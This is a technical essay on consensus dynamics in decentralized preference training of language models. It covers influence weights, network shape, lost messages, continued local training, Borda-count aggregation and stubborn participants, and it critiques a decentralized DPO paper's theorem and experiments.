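Averaging can be extremely slow to settle in large, sparse networks. If ten participants sit in a ring and use Metropolis weights, the disagreement that fades most slowly halves about every 5 rounds. In a ring of 100, halving it takes about 527 rounds, because the spectral gap shrinks with the square of the number of participants. In the ring of five that Jiang and colleagues used to test decentralized DPO, it would halve almost every round, so their test is little help in judging how slow larger networks would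 be.

The speed of mixing can also affect where the models end up, because training has to stop at some point. After three rounds with Metropolis weights, Ana's model is at 0.281 and Chen's is at 0.519, while Ben's has been at 0.4 since the first round. If mixing stops there, the group has three different models, and Ana's and Chen's are closer to their own views than the 0.4 they would reach with full agreement. Ana and Chen may prefer this outcome, but the theorem only describes the limit.

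### The weight of a hub

Ben's extra influence on the line is modest. In a larger network, one well-connected participant can have far more. Take a star of $n$ participants, in which one hub exchanges models with everyone else and the others exchange models only with the hub. Under equal averaging, the hub has $n$ models within reach, including its own, and each of the other $n-1$ participants has two. The total is $n + 2(n-1) = 3n-2$, so the hub's influence weight is

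$$c_{\text{hub}} = \frac{n}{3n-2}$$

The hub's weight is 3/7 for three participants, 0.357 for ten and 0.334 for a thousand. It never falls below a third, while each other participant's weight is $2/(3n-2)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With a thousand participants, the hub's values count 500 times as much as any other participant's.

If the hub starts at 0.9 and the other 999 participants start at 0.1, the mean starting value is 0.101, but the group settles at 0.367. This result passes the hull test, but the hub alone has moved it a third of the way across the hull, and nobody started within 0.25 of it.

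Metropolis weights would take this group to its mean, but very slowly. For the hub's column to sum to 1, the other 999 participants can give the hub's model a combined weight of at most 1, or about 0.001 each. They hear from nobody else, so they barely move in each round, and their disagreements take about 693 rounds to halve. Equal averaging halves them every round. (A server in federated training also sits at the centre of a star, but it has no preferences of its own and collects all the models before it averages them. It can therefore give every client equal weight in a single round.)

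Participants can also gain influence by moving less toward others' models. Someone who halves the weight they give to others, and shifts the difference to their own model, doubles their influence relative to everyone else's. Suppose the group uses Metropolis weights, but Chen gives Ben's model 1/6 instead of 1/3. Chen's influence weight becomes 1/2 and the other two become 1/4 each, which raises the result from 0.4 to 0.525. Equal influence therefore depends on everybody following the agreed weights. A stubborn participant is the extreme case, giving others no weight.

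*Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (2025) studies how people choose their self-weight in a game where everyone wants the most accurate final estimate, and so has a reason to give weight to others' information. A participant who instead only wants the shared model to reflect their own preferences does best by moving as little as possible toward others' values.

### When is a crowd wise?

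A hub with a third of the influence is also a problem when the group is estimating a fact. Golub and Jackson assume that each participant starts with a noisy but unbiased estimate of a true value, with independent errors. They call a group wise if the value it agrees on converges to the truth as the number of participants goes to infinity. Their condition for this is that the largest influence weight goes to zero.

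The reason is easiest to see when all the errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the group's error is then

$$\sigma^2 \sum_i c_i^2, \qquad \text{where} \qquad c_{\max}^2 \;\le\; \sum_i c_i^2 \;\le\; c_{\max}$$

The upper bound holds because each $c_i^2$ is at most $c_{\max}c_i$, and the weights sum to 1. If the largest weight goes to zero, so does the error. If it stays at a third, as in the star, the variance never falls below $\sigma^2/9$, so even with a million participants the typical error is at least a third as large as one person's.

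When links are mutual and everyone splits their attention equally, the condition means that no participant's number of neighbours may remain a fixed share of everyone's neighbour counts combined as the network grows. For other networks, Golub and Jackson show that a small group can cause the same problem as a single hub. The crowd is not wise if a group of limited size always gets some minimum share of everyone else's attention, even indirectly. Golub says that nobody has yet found conditions on the network that are both exact and easy to interpret.

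How quickly a network agrees doesn't determine whether it is wise. Under equal averaging, a star agrees quickly but isn't wise, and a designer who checks only that models converge quickly would choose it over a large ring. The ring is wise, since everyone has an influence weight of $1/n$, but it takes a very long time to agree.

The condition is less reassuring for preferences, because there may be no true value to find and what matters is whether the result represents the group. Suppose a tenth of the participants each have 90 models within reach, including their own, and the rest each have 10. Under equal averaging, the well-connected tenth has half of the influence. Each individual's weight still goes to zero as the group grows, so the crowd is wise in Golub and Jackson's sense. But if the well-connected tenth starts at 0.9 and everyone else starts at 0.1, the group settles at 0.5, although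 the mean of its starting values is 0.18.

The difference between the result and the mean $\bar{x}$ depends on how influence and values go together:

$$x_\infty - \bar{x} = \sum_i \Big(c_i - \frac{1}{n}\Big)\big(x_i(0) - \bar{x}\big)$$

If well-connected participants hold the same mix of views as everyone else, the sum is zero. It is large when participants' views are related to how well connected they are, which seems likely in practice. For example, large hospitals may have more links than small clinics and also want a more cautious assistant. An audit that looked only for a dominant participant would miss this effect.

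### One-way and lost messages

The analysis so far assumes that everybody averages at the same time and receives every message. Real networks are less orderly, and participants may find it easier to send their models without waiting for a reply. In broadcast gossip, one randomly chosen participant at a time sends its model to all its neighbours, who move their own models part of the way towards it while the sender's stays the same. Aysal, Yildiz and colleagues (2009), in *Broadcast Gossip Algorithms for Consensus*, proved that the group still reaches agreement. The value it agrees on is random, and its expectation is the group's mean.

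The final value can vary widely around its expected value. Suppose only Ana and Chen take part, and the listener always moves halfway to the sender. Each broadcast discards half of the interval between them, and which half depends on who happens to speak. The final value is therefore equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. When Ben, whose value lies between theirs, also takes part, the expected result is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.16. Rerunning the procedure with the same three people could easily produce 0.25 or 0.55.

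Adding participants doesn't necessarily help. If everyone hears every broadcast and moves halfway each time, the first broadcast contributes half of the final value, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Whoever speaks first therefore has at least half of the influence, even in a group of a million. *Broadcast gossip averaging algorithms* (2010) also found that the error persists in large networks where everyone hears everyone. Smaller steps make the result less random. If listeners move only a tenth of the way, the first broadcast contributes only a tenth of the final value, but the group needs more broadcasts to agree.

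Lost messages can also shift the result. Suppose that in the first round with Metropolis weights, Ben's model reaches Chen but Chen's doesn't reach Ben. Ben can add the missing weight of one third to his own model, which keeps his row summing to 1. He then moves to 0.167 instead of 0.4, and the group's mean falls to 0.322, where the group settles if all later messages arrive. If the link had failed in both directions and Chen had made the same adjustment, the mean would have stayed at 0.4.

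In one-way gossip, a lost message has the same effect as a message that nobody sent. Gerencsér and Hendrickx (2015), in *Push sum with transmission failures*, note that if all messages are equally likely to be lost, losses slow the process down without changing the distribution of the result. Unequal losses do change it. If two clinics take turns at random sending each other their models, and half of one clinic's messages are lost while all of the other's arrive, the clinic with the bad connection has an expected influence of 1/3 instead of 1/2. A rural hospital could therefore take part in every round and still count for less than a city hospital because its internet connection is less reliable.

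### How push-sum corrects uneven weights

Participants can correct for uneven influence by keeping track of it. Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke (2003), in *Gossip-Based Computation of Aggregate Information*, introduced a method called push-sum, in which every participant holds a value and a counter that starts at 1. In each round, participants divide both into shares, keep one share and send the others to their neighbours. They then add the shares they receive to the one they kept. Each participant's estimate of the average is its value divided by its counter.

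If Ana, Ben and Chen split everything equally between themselves and their neighbours, they have the following after one round:

| | Value | Counter | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.117 | 0.833 | 0.14 |
| Ben | 0.567 | 1.333 | 0.425 |
| Chen | 0.517 | 0.833 | 0.62 |

The values still add up to 1.2 and the counters to 3. Because of his position, Ben eventually holds 3/7 of both totals, while Ana and Chen each hold 2/7. Ben's extra share cancels when he divides his value by his counter, so all three estimates converge to 1.2/3, or 0.4. For a real model, the value is the full list of parameters and the counter is one extra number, so the correction adds almost nothing to the traffic.

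Push-sum also works when links run in only one direction, as long as everyone can still reach everyone else. Doubly stochastic weights are hard to set up in such networks because each participant would have to coordinate the weights it gives with the weights it receives. In push-sum, a sender only needs to know how many others will receive its shares. In the star, push-sum shrinks disagreements about as fast as equal averaging does, but the group ends up at its mean, so speed no longer conflicts with equal influence.

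The correction works only if every message arrives, because a lost message removes the share it carried from the total. If Chen's first message to Ben is lost and everything else arrives, the values add up to 0.75 and the counters to 2.5, so the group settles at 0.3. Chen's influence falls to 0.2, and Ana and Ben have 0.4 each. Gerencsér and Hendrickx proved that push-sum with undetected losses still leads to agreement on a value in the convex hull of the starting values, but the influence weights become random.

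In *Distributed Algorithms for Consensus and Coordination*, Domínguez-García, Hadjicostis and Vaidya (2011) handle lost messages by sending running totals. Each message contains the sum of everything the sender has sent along that link, and the receiver subtracts the last total that got through. The next message to arrive therefore makes up for all the missing ones, and the group converges to its exact mean. *Convergence Rate Analysis of Ratio Consensus Algorithms with Column-Allowable Matrices* (2026), which derives bounds on the speed of push-sum, describes the same remedy. Each receiver has to store one total for every neighbour that sends to it, and for a large language model each total is as big as the model.

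## What changes when participants keep training on their own preferences?

In pure averaging, people's preferences affect the result only through the starting models. Decentralized DPO adds a training step to every round, so preferences keep changing the models throughout.

To see the effect, return to the squared-distance loss used earlier in place of the DPO loss, and let it be steeper for some participants than for others:

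$$f_i(\theta) = \frac{a_i}{2}(\theta - v_i)^2$$

Here $v_i$ is the participant's own value, and the curvature $a_i$ measures how quickly the loss rises as the model moves away from it. Most smooth losses look roughly like this near their minimum. The gradient is $a_i(\theta - v_i)$, so a round of mixing and training gives

$$\theta_i(t+1) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,\theta_j(t) - \eta a_i\big(\theta_i(t) - v_i\big)$$

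This is still a weighted average. Participant $i$'s current model has weight $W_{ii} - \eta a_i$, the neighbours' models keep their weights $W_{ij}$, and the remaining $\eta a_i$ goes to the fixed value $v_i$. With Metropolis weights and $\eta a = 0.1$, Ana's next model is 57% her current model, 33% Ben's and 10% her own value of 0.1. Training on local data makes Ana an anchored participant, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model of social influence. She moves towards others but is always pulled back towards her own fixed value.

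### Where the models come to rest

The models stop moving when mixing and training cancel out. Setting $\theta(t+1) = \theta(t)$ and writing $A$ for the table with the curvatures on its diagonal gives

$$\theta = W\theta - \eta A(\theta - v), \qquad \text{or} \qquad (I - W + \eta A)\,\theta = \eta A v$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. For Ana, Ben and Chen, this is three equations:

$$\begin{aligned} 0.433\,\theta_A - 0.333\,\theta_B &= 0.01 \\ -0.333\,\theta_A + 0.767\,\theta_B - 0.333\,\theta_C &= 0.02 \\ -0.333\,\theta_B + 0.433\,\theta_C &= 0.09 \end{aligned}$$

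The solution is 0.317 for Ana's model, 0.382 for Ben's and 0.501 for Chen's. Their mean is still 0.4, but the models never reach a common value, and none is within 0.1 of any participant's value.

The starting models do not appear in these equations. If all three people begin with a copy of the same model at 0.7, pure averaging leaves them at 0.7 forever, whereas continued training takes them to the same three resting points. Each resting point is a weighted average of the people's own values, with these weights:

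| | Ana's value | Ben's value | Chen's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's model | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Ben's model | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Chen's model | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The weights are never negative and each row sums to 1 (apart from rounding), so the resting points are in the convex hull.

The models can leave the hull before they settle if the training step is too large. *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent* (Yuan, Ling and Yin, 2013) gives an example in which three participants all want the value 1, but their models start at 1, 0 and 2. At a critical step size, the second and third models swap values forever. With a larger step, they move further from 1 each round.

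### Disagreement that training preserves

Section 3's spectral gap told us how fast averaging brings participants together. When training continues, the gap also affects how far apart they stay. Take a pattern of disagreement that mixing multiplies by $\lambda$ each round. If everyone has the same curvature, the resting-point equation says that the fraction of the pattern that survives is

$$\frac{\eta a}{1 - \lambda + \eta a}$$

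For the disagreement between Ana and Chen, $\lambda$ is 2/3, so 23% of it remains, and their models end up 0.185 apart instead of 0.8. Yuan and colleagues prove a similar bound for general convex losses, in which a model's distance from the group's mean is at most proportional to the step size divided by the spectral gap.

In large, sparse networks, almost all of the disagreement can survive. In a ring of 100 participants with Metropolis weights and $\eta a = 0.1$, about 99% of it remains when values change gradually around the ring, so that neighbours are like-minded and participants on opposite sides disagree. Only 7% remains when values alternate between high and low from one neighbour to the next. Hospitals that link up mainly with similar hospitals would therefore keep something close to their regional views, and the network as a whole might never have a shared model. The hospitals may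 want this, but a developer who expects consensus will not get it by running the process for longer.

Smaller steps bring the models closer together but take more rounds. With $\eta a = 0.01$, the models of Ana, Ben and Chen settle at 0.389, 0.398 and 0.413. If all three start from a shared model at 0.7, the distance between their mean and 0.4 halves every 69 rounds with this step, compared with every 7 rounds with the larger one.

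To reach full agreement, participants can shrink the step as training goes on, but it must not shrink too quickly. If the step in round $t$ is proportional to $1/t^2$, the steps add up to a finite total, and training can stall before it overcomes the influence of the starting models. Steps proportional to $1/t$ avoid this problem because their sum is infinite. *On the convergence of decentralized gradient descent with diminishing stepsize, revisited* (2022) analyses steps that shrink like $1/t^p$, with $p$ no greater than 1.

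Participants can also agree without shrinking their steps if each follows a running estimate of the group's average gradient instead of its own gradient. *A general framework for decentralized optimization with first-order methods* (Xin, Pu and colleagues, 2020) reviews this method, called gradient tracking. Each participant updates its estimate by mixing it with its neighbours' estimates and adding the latest change in its own gradient. Ana, Ben and Chen would then all reach 0.4 with a fixed step, but they would have to send twice as much data, and Ana's model would no longer stay closer to her own views.

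### Whose preferences count most

Multiply each participant's resting-point equation by their influence weight $c_i$ and add the results. The mixing terms cancel, because $c = cW$, and what remains is

$$\sum_i c_i a_i(\theta_i - v_i) = 0$$

As the steps shrink, all the $\theta_i$ approach a single value $\theta$, so

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i c_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i c_i a_i}$$

This is the minimum of $\sum_i c_i f_i$, the influence-weighted sum of the losses. The same holds for other convex losses. *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (2013) notes that changing the weights moves the group from one Pareto-optimal point to another, where nobody's loss can fall unless somebody else's rises.

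With equal curvatures, the result matches pure averaging: 0.4 with Metropolis weights and 0.371 with equal averaging. Suppose instead that Chen's curvature is 3 and the others' is 1. This could happen if Chen has three times as many preference pairs and sums their losses instead of averaging them. With Metropolis weights, the group then settles at (0.1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.9)/5, or 0.6. Data that determines a participant's value more precisely counts for more, even though everyone has the same influence weight. If the three had trained separately and then averaged their models, they would have reached 0.4.

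A fixed step produces only part of this effect. With $\eta = 0.1$, the models settle at 0.413, 0.507 and 0.693, and their mean is 0.538.

Influence and curvature multiply, so more of one can make up for less of the other. *Row-Stochastic Matrices Can Provably Outperform Doubly Stochastic Matrices in Decentralized Learning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of deliberately giving participants unequal weights. A group can multiply the losses by the desired weights and mix with a doubly stochastic matrix, or leave the losses unchanged and choose a mixing matrix with those influence weights. Both methods are meant to reach the same minimum. To give Chen 60% of the total weight, the group could triple Chen's loss or use influence weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and it would reach 0.6 either way. Liu and colleagues find that changing the mixing matrix can be faster, even when its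 spectral gap is smaller. They recommend giving participants with more weight proportionally more links.

This equivalence also creates a loophole, because Chen can triple the loss, or take training steps three times as large, without telling anyone. Neighbours can check that the mixing weights follow the agreed rule, since these depend only on who is connected to whom, but the training step happens on Chen's machine. A doubly stochastic matrix therefore guarantees equal influence only if participants also train in the same way.

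Where the group settles also depends on the optimiser. Both tests of decentralized DPO described below used AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size, so tripling a loss has almost no effect on the updates. With exact gradients and small steps, Ana and Chen would each shift the group's model by about the same amount per step, however far they were from it, and the group would settle near Ben's 0.2, the median. Random noise in the gradients weakens this effect, but results for plain gradient steps still may not hold for AdamW.

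### Pooled data and averaged models

If the mixing matrix is doubly stochastic, the training steps shrink over time, and everyone holds the same amount of data, the group minimises the plain average of its members' losses. A central developer who collected all the preference pairs would minimise the same average. With continued training, gossip therefore leads to the model that fits everyone's pooled data instead of the average of everyone's finished models.

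For preference losses, the two targets differ even when everyone has equally many pairs. Suppose that Ana and Ben are indifferent between a refusal and an answer, choosing each half the time, and Chen chooses the refusal 99% of the time. In the pooled data, the refusal wins (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.99)/3 of the comparisons, so the best-fitting model gives it a 66% chance of winning. If the three instead train separately and average their scores, the relevant numbers are the score differences, which are 0, 0 and 4.6. The average is 1.53, which corresponds to 82%. (Averaging parameters has the same effect as averaging scores if the scores are linear in the parameters, which neural networks' scores are not.)

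The results differ because the preference loss has a bounded gradient. If $\theta$ is the difference between the two scores and $p_i$ is the share of comparisons in which participant $i$ chooses the refusal, the gradient is $\sigma(\theta) - p_i$, and its magnitude never exceeds 1, however strongly the participant feels. If Chen chose the refusal 99.99% of the time, the pooled result under continued training would rise only to 67%, while averaging the scores from separate training would give 96%. A single participant who is almost perfectly consistent can therefore dominate the result under separate training, whereas continued training limits each person to roughly one vote.

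The curvature of the preference loss at its minimum is $p_i(1 - p_i)$, which is 0.25 for Ana and Ben but only about 0.01 for Chen. More consistent preferences therefore don't necessarily mean higher curvature. If the losses are summed, a participant gains influence by having more data, but not by having more extreme preferences.

### The Borda count

When there are more than two answers, pooled preference learning ranks them by the Borda score introduced earlier, which comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule and is also called the Borda count. Written as a formula, it is

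$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, and $p(a,a)$ counts as 1/2. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that pooled learning produces this ranking, assuming unlimited data, a flexible model, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a small penalty on large scores.

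The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score $u(a)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big) + k\,u(a) = \sum_b p(a,b) = n\,\text{BC}(a)$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $u(a)$ for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

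Decentralized DPO should produce the same ranking if it reaches the pooled minimum and everyone judges the same kinds of pairs. For example, let Ana, Ben and Chen compare assistants that refuse risky requests at rates of 0, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.5, always preferring the one closest to their own value. The table shows how many of the other three assistants each person ranks below the one in that row:

| Refusal rate | Ana | Ben | Chen | Total |
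|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The totals put the assistants in the order of their Borda counts. The assistant at 0.15 wins, although only Ben ranks it first. The assistant at 0.5 finishes above the one at 0, although Ana and Ben both prefer 0, which would have won two votes to one if those had been the only options. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers are in the data. Participants in a gossip network may generate their own answers for comparison, so they can affect the outcome through their choice of answers as well as their judgements.

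Participants can also gain by lying. If Ana pretends that 0.15 is her last choice, its total falls from 7 to 5, and her real favourite, 0.1, wins with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators in central training have the same incentive. Gossip makes such lies harder to detect, because nobody else sees Ana's preference pairs.

The Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps school students apply to college, and ask whether it should mention a grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 point each because the information slightly annoys them, while the other 20% gain 10 points each. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, but only a fifth of users prefer it, so a model trained on the pooled preferences learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan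 and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone when the data doesn't record why people's choices differ. The Borda ranking and the ranking by average benefit agree in some cases, such as when people's differences from the average have the same distribution for every answer and are independent across answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some annotators judged how helpful answers were and others judged how harmless they were. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both. The annotators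 were following different instructions, so this is not a clean case of people with different values, but it does show that pooling judgments can produce a model that matches neither group's standard.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Jiang, in the work on decentralized DPO that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proves a bound on the gradient after $R$ rounds:

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=0}^{R-1}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\bar\theta^{\,r})\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\big(\mathcal{L}(\bar\theta^{\,0}) - \mathcal{L}^*\big)}{\eta R} + \frac{32L^2\eta^2\zeta^2}{1-\rho^2} + \frac{16L^2\eta^2\kappa^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

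On the left, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average of the participants' losses and $\bar\theta^{\,r}$ is the average of their models in round $r$. The gradient is zero when a small change to the average model would not reduce the average loss. On the right, the first term shrinks as training continues. $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss, $L$ limits how quickly gradients can change, $\zeta^2$ measures random noise in the gradients, and $\kappa^2$ measures how much the participants' gradients differ from one another. $\rho$ is the factor by which the most persistent disagreement shrinks each round. If the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$, the right-hand side falls towards zero as $R$ grows.

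The theorem assumes a connected network with a symmetric, doubly stochastic mixing matrix and a fixed upper limit on $\kappa$. Jiang works out the constants for log-linear models, in which each option's probability depends on a weighted sum of its features. Jiang argues that the qualitative conclusions extend to language models, which are not log-linear.

One step of the printed proof drops a factor of 2 when it bounds how far the models are from their average. Correcting this replaces $1-\rho^2$ with its square in the denominator of the $\kappa^2$ term, up to a constant. The corrected term agrees with the resting-point formula, in which the squared distance between models grows with one over the square of the spectral gap. For the ring of 100, dividing by the square multiplies the term by about 145,000 instead of 380. The bound still falls to zero as $R$ grows, so the main conclusion holds,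 but sparse networks may need far more rounds than the theorem suggests.

Even the repaired theorem is little help in determining whose preferences win. It assumes that every participant's loss has equal weight, and the gradient can be zero at a model that nobody likes. It also concerns the average model, which no participant uses. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chen, the mean stays at 0.4 in every round, so the left-hand side of the bound is always zero, even while Ana's and Chen's models are far apart.

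### Five participants in four networks

Jiang tested the effect of the network's shape by connecting five participants in a path, a ring, a star and a complete network, in which everyone is linked to everyone else. Jiang measured the consensus error, which is the average squared distance between the participants' parameters and their mean. One dataset came from Reddit votes and the other from judgements about an assistant's helpfulness and harmlessness.

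| Network | $\rho$ according to Jiang | Error, Reddit data | Error, assistant data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| Ring | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Path | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Star | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.72 |

Except in the star, better-connected participants stay closer together, as expected. Jiang writes that the results closely follow the theorem's $1/(1-\rho^2)$, but this predicts that the path's error is about three times the ring's. The measured ratios are about nine and six, and the squared version predicts about nine.

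The star has the largest error, although its reported $\rho$ of 0.45 is smaller than the ring's. Jiang attributes this to the special position of the hub in a small network. However, a doubly stochastic matrix for this star cannot have a $\rho$ of 0.45. The hub can accept a total weight of at most 1 from its four neighbours, so on average each neighbour gives the hub at most 1/4, and $\rho$ is at least 0.75. Metropolis weights, which reproduce Jiang's figures for the path and the ring, give 0.8. This value puts the star between the ring and the path, which explains why its error is larger than the ring's but not why it is larger than the path's. If the experiment did use weights with a $\rho$ of 0.45, they weren't doubly stochastic, and neither the theorem nor equal influence applies.

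Jiang also compared the ring with federated and central training, and the ring reached the smallest gradient. Jiang attributes this to the ring's participants taking five training steps per round, compared with three for the federated ones, and to central training processing fewer pairs per round. The result therefore doesn't show that gossip is better. The experiment did not measure how well the final models matched each participant's preferences.

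### Five ways to handle the reference model

Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when participants change their reference models during training. They trained for 50 rounds on 120 preference pairs, using the model with 16 million parameters described earlier, and obtained these final losses:

| Training | Reference model | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One for all the data | 0.42 |
| Gossip on a ring | Each participant's own, frozen at the start | 0.55 |
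| Federated | Reset to the shared model every 4 rounds | 0.62 |
| Federated | Not synchronised | 0.68–0.70 |
| Gossip on a ring | Reset to an average of neighbours' models every 4 rounds | 0.68–0.70 |

Training starts from a loss of 0.693, so by this measure participants learned almost nothing with the last two methods. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to reference drift. They argue that in the gossip run with resets, the references kept changing before participants could learn from them. Gossip did best when participants kept their references unchanged.

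The losses may not be comparable, though. If a participant resets the reference to its current model, the loss returns to 0.693, no matter how much the model has learned. If Jiang and colleagues computed the loss with the current references, as the training does, frequent resets would keep it high even in a successful run. A fixed test on 60 pairs kept aside for evaluation is more informative. The centrally trained model favoured the preferred answer in about 67% of them, or 40 pairs, when guessing would get 30. All the distributed methods did worse, but with so few pairs, differences of three or four between them could easily be chance.

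They also report that the spectral gap of their ring is 0.5. Each participant gave its own model a weight of 1/2 and each of its two neighbours 1/4, so the slowest disagreement shrinks by a factor of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi}{5}\right) \approx 0.65$$

The gap is therefore about 0.35. Mixing at this speed would remove 97% of any disagreement within eight rounds, yet the models were still about 0.13 apart after 50, so slow mixing cannot be the cause. Continued training with a fixed step size can explain the remaining difference, because it keeps pulling each model toward its participant's own data.

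The federated runs had lower distances, 0.10 to 0.12, than the gossip runs, but Jiang and colleagues measured distance from the mean in the federated runs and from one particular participant in the gossip runs. If five models are all equally far from one another, measuring from a participant instead of the mean raises the figure by about a quarter, which is enough to account for the difference.

### Does reference drift stop models from learning?

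Jiang and colleagues use an example to show that reference drift can halt training. Two clients have opposite preferences about the same pair of answers, and each client's reference slightly favours a different answer. The clients' gradients nearly cancel, so the shared model stops improving. According to the paper, this would not happen if both clients had the same reference.

But it would. Let $d$ be the model's log-odds of refusing instead of answering, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the log-odds for the two references. If the first client always prefers the refusal and the second always prefers the answer, their gradients with respect to $d$ are

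$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_1 - d)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad +\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(d - r_2)\big)$$

The two clients' gradients cancel when $d = (r_1 + r_2)/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, references at 0.2 and −0.2 and a model at 0, the gradients are −0.0505 and +0.0505. With both references at 0, they are −0.05 and +0.05. Training stalls in both cases because the clients have opposite preferences. As in the earlier example of two people with opposite preferences, the score difference that best fits the pooled data is zero, which would mean indifference between the two responses, and neither client is indifferent.

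Reference drift causes a different problem, which is easiest to see when people agree. Suppose two clients both choose the refusal 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1, and $\beta$ is 1. If the first client's reference is equally likely to refuse or answer, its best model refuses 73% of the time. If the second client's reference has log-odds of 2 in favour of refusing, its best model has log-odds of 3 and refuses 95% of the time. Averaging their models then produces a compromise between two refusal rates that differ only because the clients started from different references.

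The simplest way to prevent this is for all participants to download the same public model at the start and keep it as their reference throughout. They can compare digital fingerprints to check that their files match, and they don't need a server to coordinate later updates.

The participants' choice of a common reference model still affects the outcome, especially on the questions that divide them most evenly, because DPO keeps the reference model's odds when people's preferences cancel out. If that model refuses a certain request 80% of the time and the participants are evenly split, the trained model will also refuse it 80% of the time.

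## What do participants who never give way do to the result?

A stubborn participant sends out models like everyone else but ignores the ones it receives. A hospital may have a legal duty to keep a fixed policy on risky requests, or a software fault may discard incoming models without anyone noticing. Innocent causes like these affect the other participants in the same way as malicious ones.

### One stubborn participant

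Suppose that nobody trains any more, and that Ana and Ben mix with Metropolis weights while Chen stays at 0.9. In the first round, Ana moves to 0.133 and Ben to 0.4, just as they would if Chen were also mixing. Ana's value stops changing only when it equals Ben's, and Ben's stops only when it is halfway between Ana's and Chen's. Both conditions hold only if all three values are 0.9, so Ana and Ben end up there.

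This follows from Proskurnikov and Tempo's condition for agreement, under which only the starting values of participants who can influence everyone affect the result. Nobody can influence Chen, so only Chen meets the condition and has an influence weight of 1. Even if a million other people start at 0.1, they all end at 0.9 if Chen's model can reach them all through intermediaries. Baumann, Sokolov and Tyloo (2019) derive the same result in *A Laplacian Approach to Stubborn Agents and their Role in Opinion Formation* for a model in which opinions change continuously instead of in rounds. The outcome passes the match test because Chen holds it, but it ignores everyone else's starting values.

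The network determines only how long this takes. On the line, Ana needs 33 rounds to come within 0.01 of Chen, compared with 11 when Chen was moving too. The time varies much more in a group of 1,000 under equal averaging:

| Network | Stubborn participant | Rounds to halve the others' distance |
|---|---|---|
| Star | the hub | 1 |
| Complete | anyone | 693 |
| Star | anyone but the hub | about 2,080 |

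In the complete network, the other 999 participants agree with one another after a single round. From then on, the stubborn model is one of the thousand that each of them averages, so it closes a thousandth of the remaining gap per round. After 50 rounds, the length of the reference-model test described earlier, they would have moved only 5% of the way. A single stubborn participant in a large, well-connected network may therefore do little harm before training stops, unless it is a hub. (Populations of language models that exchange answers instead of parameters may behave differently, because a committed minority may need a minimum size to win over the rest.)

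### Two who disagree

If Ana is stubborn as well, nobody can influence everyone, and the group can't agree. Each round, Ben averages 0.1, his own value and 0.9. His value goes from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.467 and 0.489, and settles at 0.5. It would settle there from any starting point, because each round shrinks its distance from 0.5 to a third of what it was. Ana and Chen keep the values they wanted, while Ben, the only one who compromises, ends at a value that none of the three started with.

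Ben's starting value disappears because each round his new model is an equal average of Ana's, Chen's and his own from the previous round. Ana's and Chen's models never change, so only the third that comes from his own model carries any of his starting value. After $t$ rounds, that value makes up only $(1/3)^t$ of his model.

In a larger network, the same tracing becomes a random walk. Start at participant $i$ and step to participant $j$ with probability $W_{ij}$, then continue in the same way from there until the walk reaches someone stubborn. Let $h_i(s)$ be the chance that the first stubborn participant it reaches is $s$. After one step from an ordinary participant, the walk is at one of the participants within reach and faces the chances that apply from there, so

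$$h_i(s) = \sum_j W_{ij}\,h_j(s)$$

At the stubborn participants themselves, the chance is 1 for $s$ and 0 for the others. Now multiply each chance by the stubborn participant's value $x_s$ and add up the results. The sum satisfies the same equation, $x_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, that the models must satisfy to be at rest. If everyone can hear from at least one stubborn participant, directly or indirectly, these equations have only one solution, so

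$$x_i(\infty) = \sum_{s\ \text{stubborn}} h_i(s)\,x_s$$

Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, prove this for rounds in which everyone updates at once. They also point out that the resting values match the voltages in an electrical circuit where each link is a resistor and each stubborn participant is a battery that holds one point at a fixed voltage.

According to the formula, everyone ends up in the convex hull of the stubborn participants' values, which can be much smaller than the hull of the whole group's starting values. If the only stubborn participants are at 0.8 and 0.9, everyone ends up between 0.8 and 0.9, even if all the others started near 0.1.

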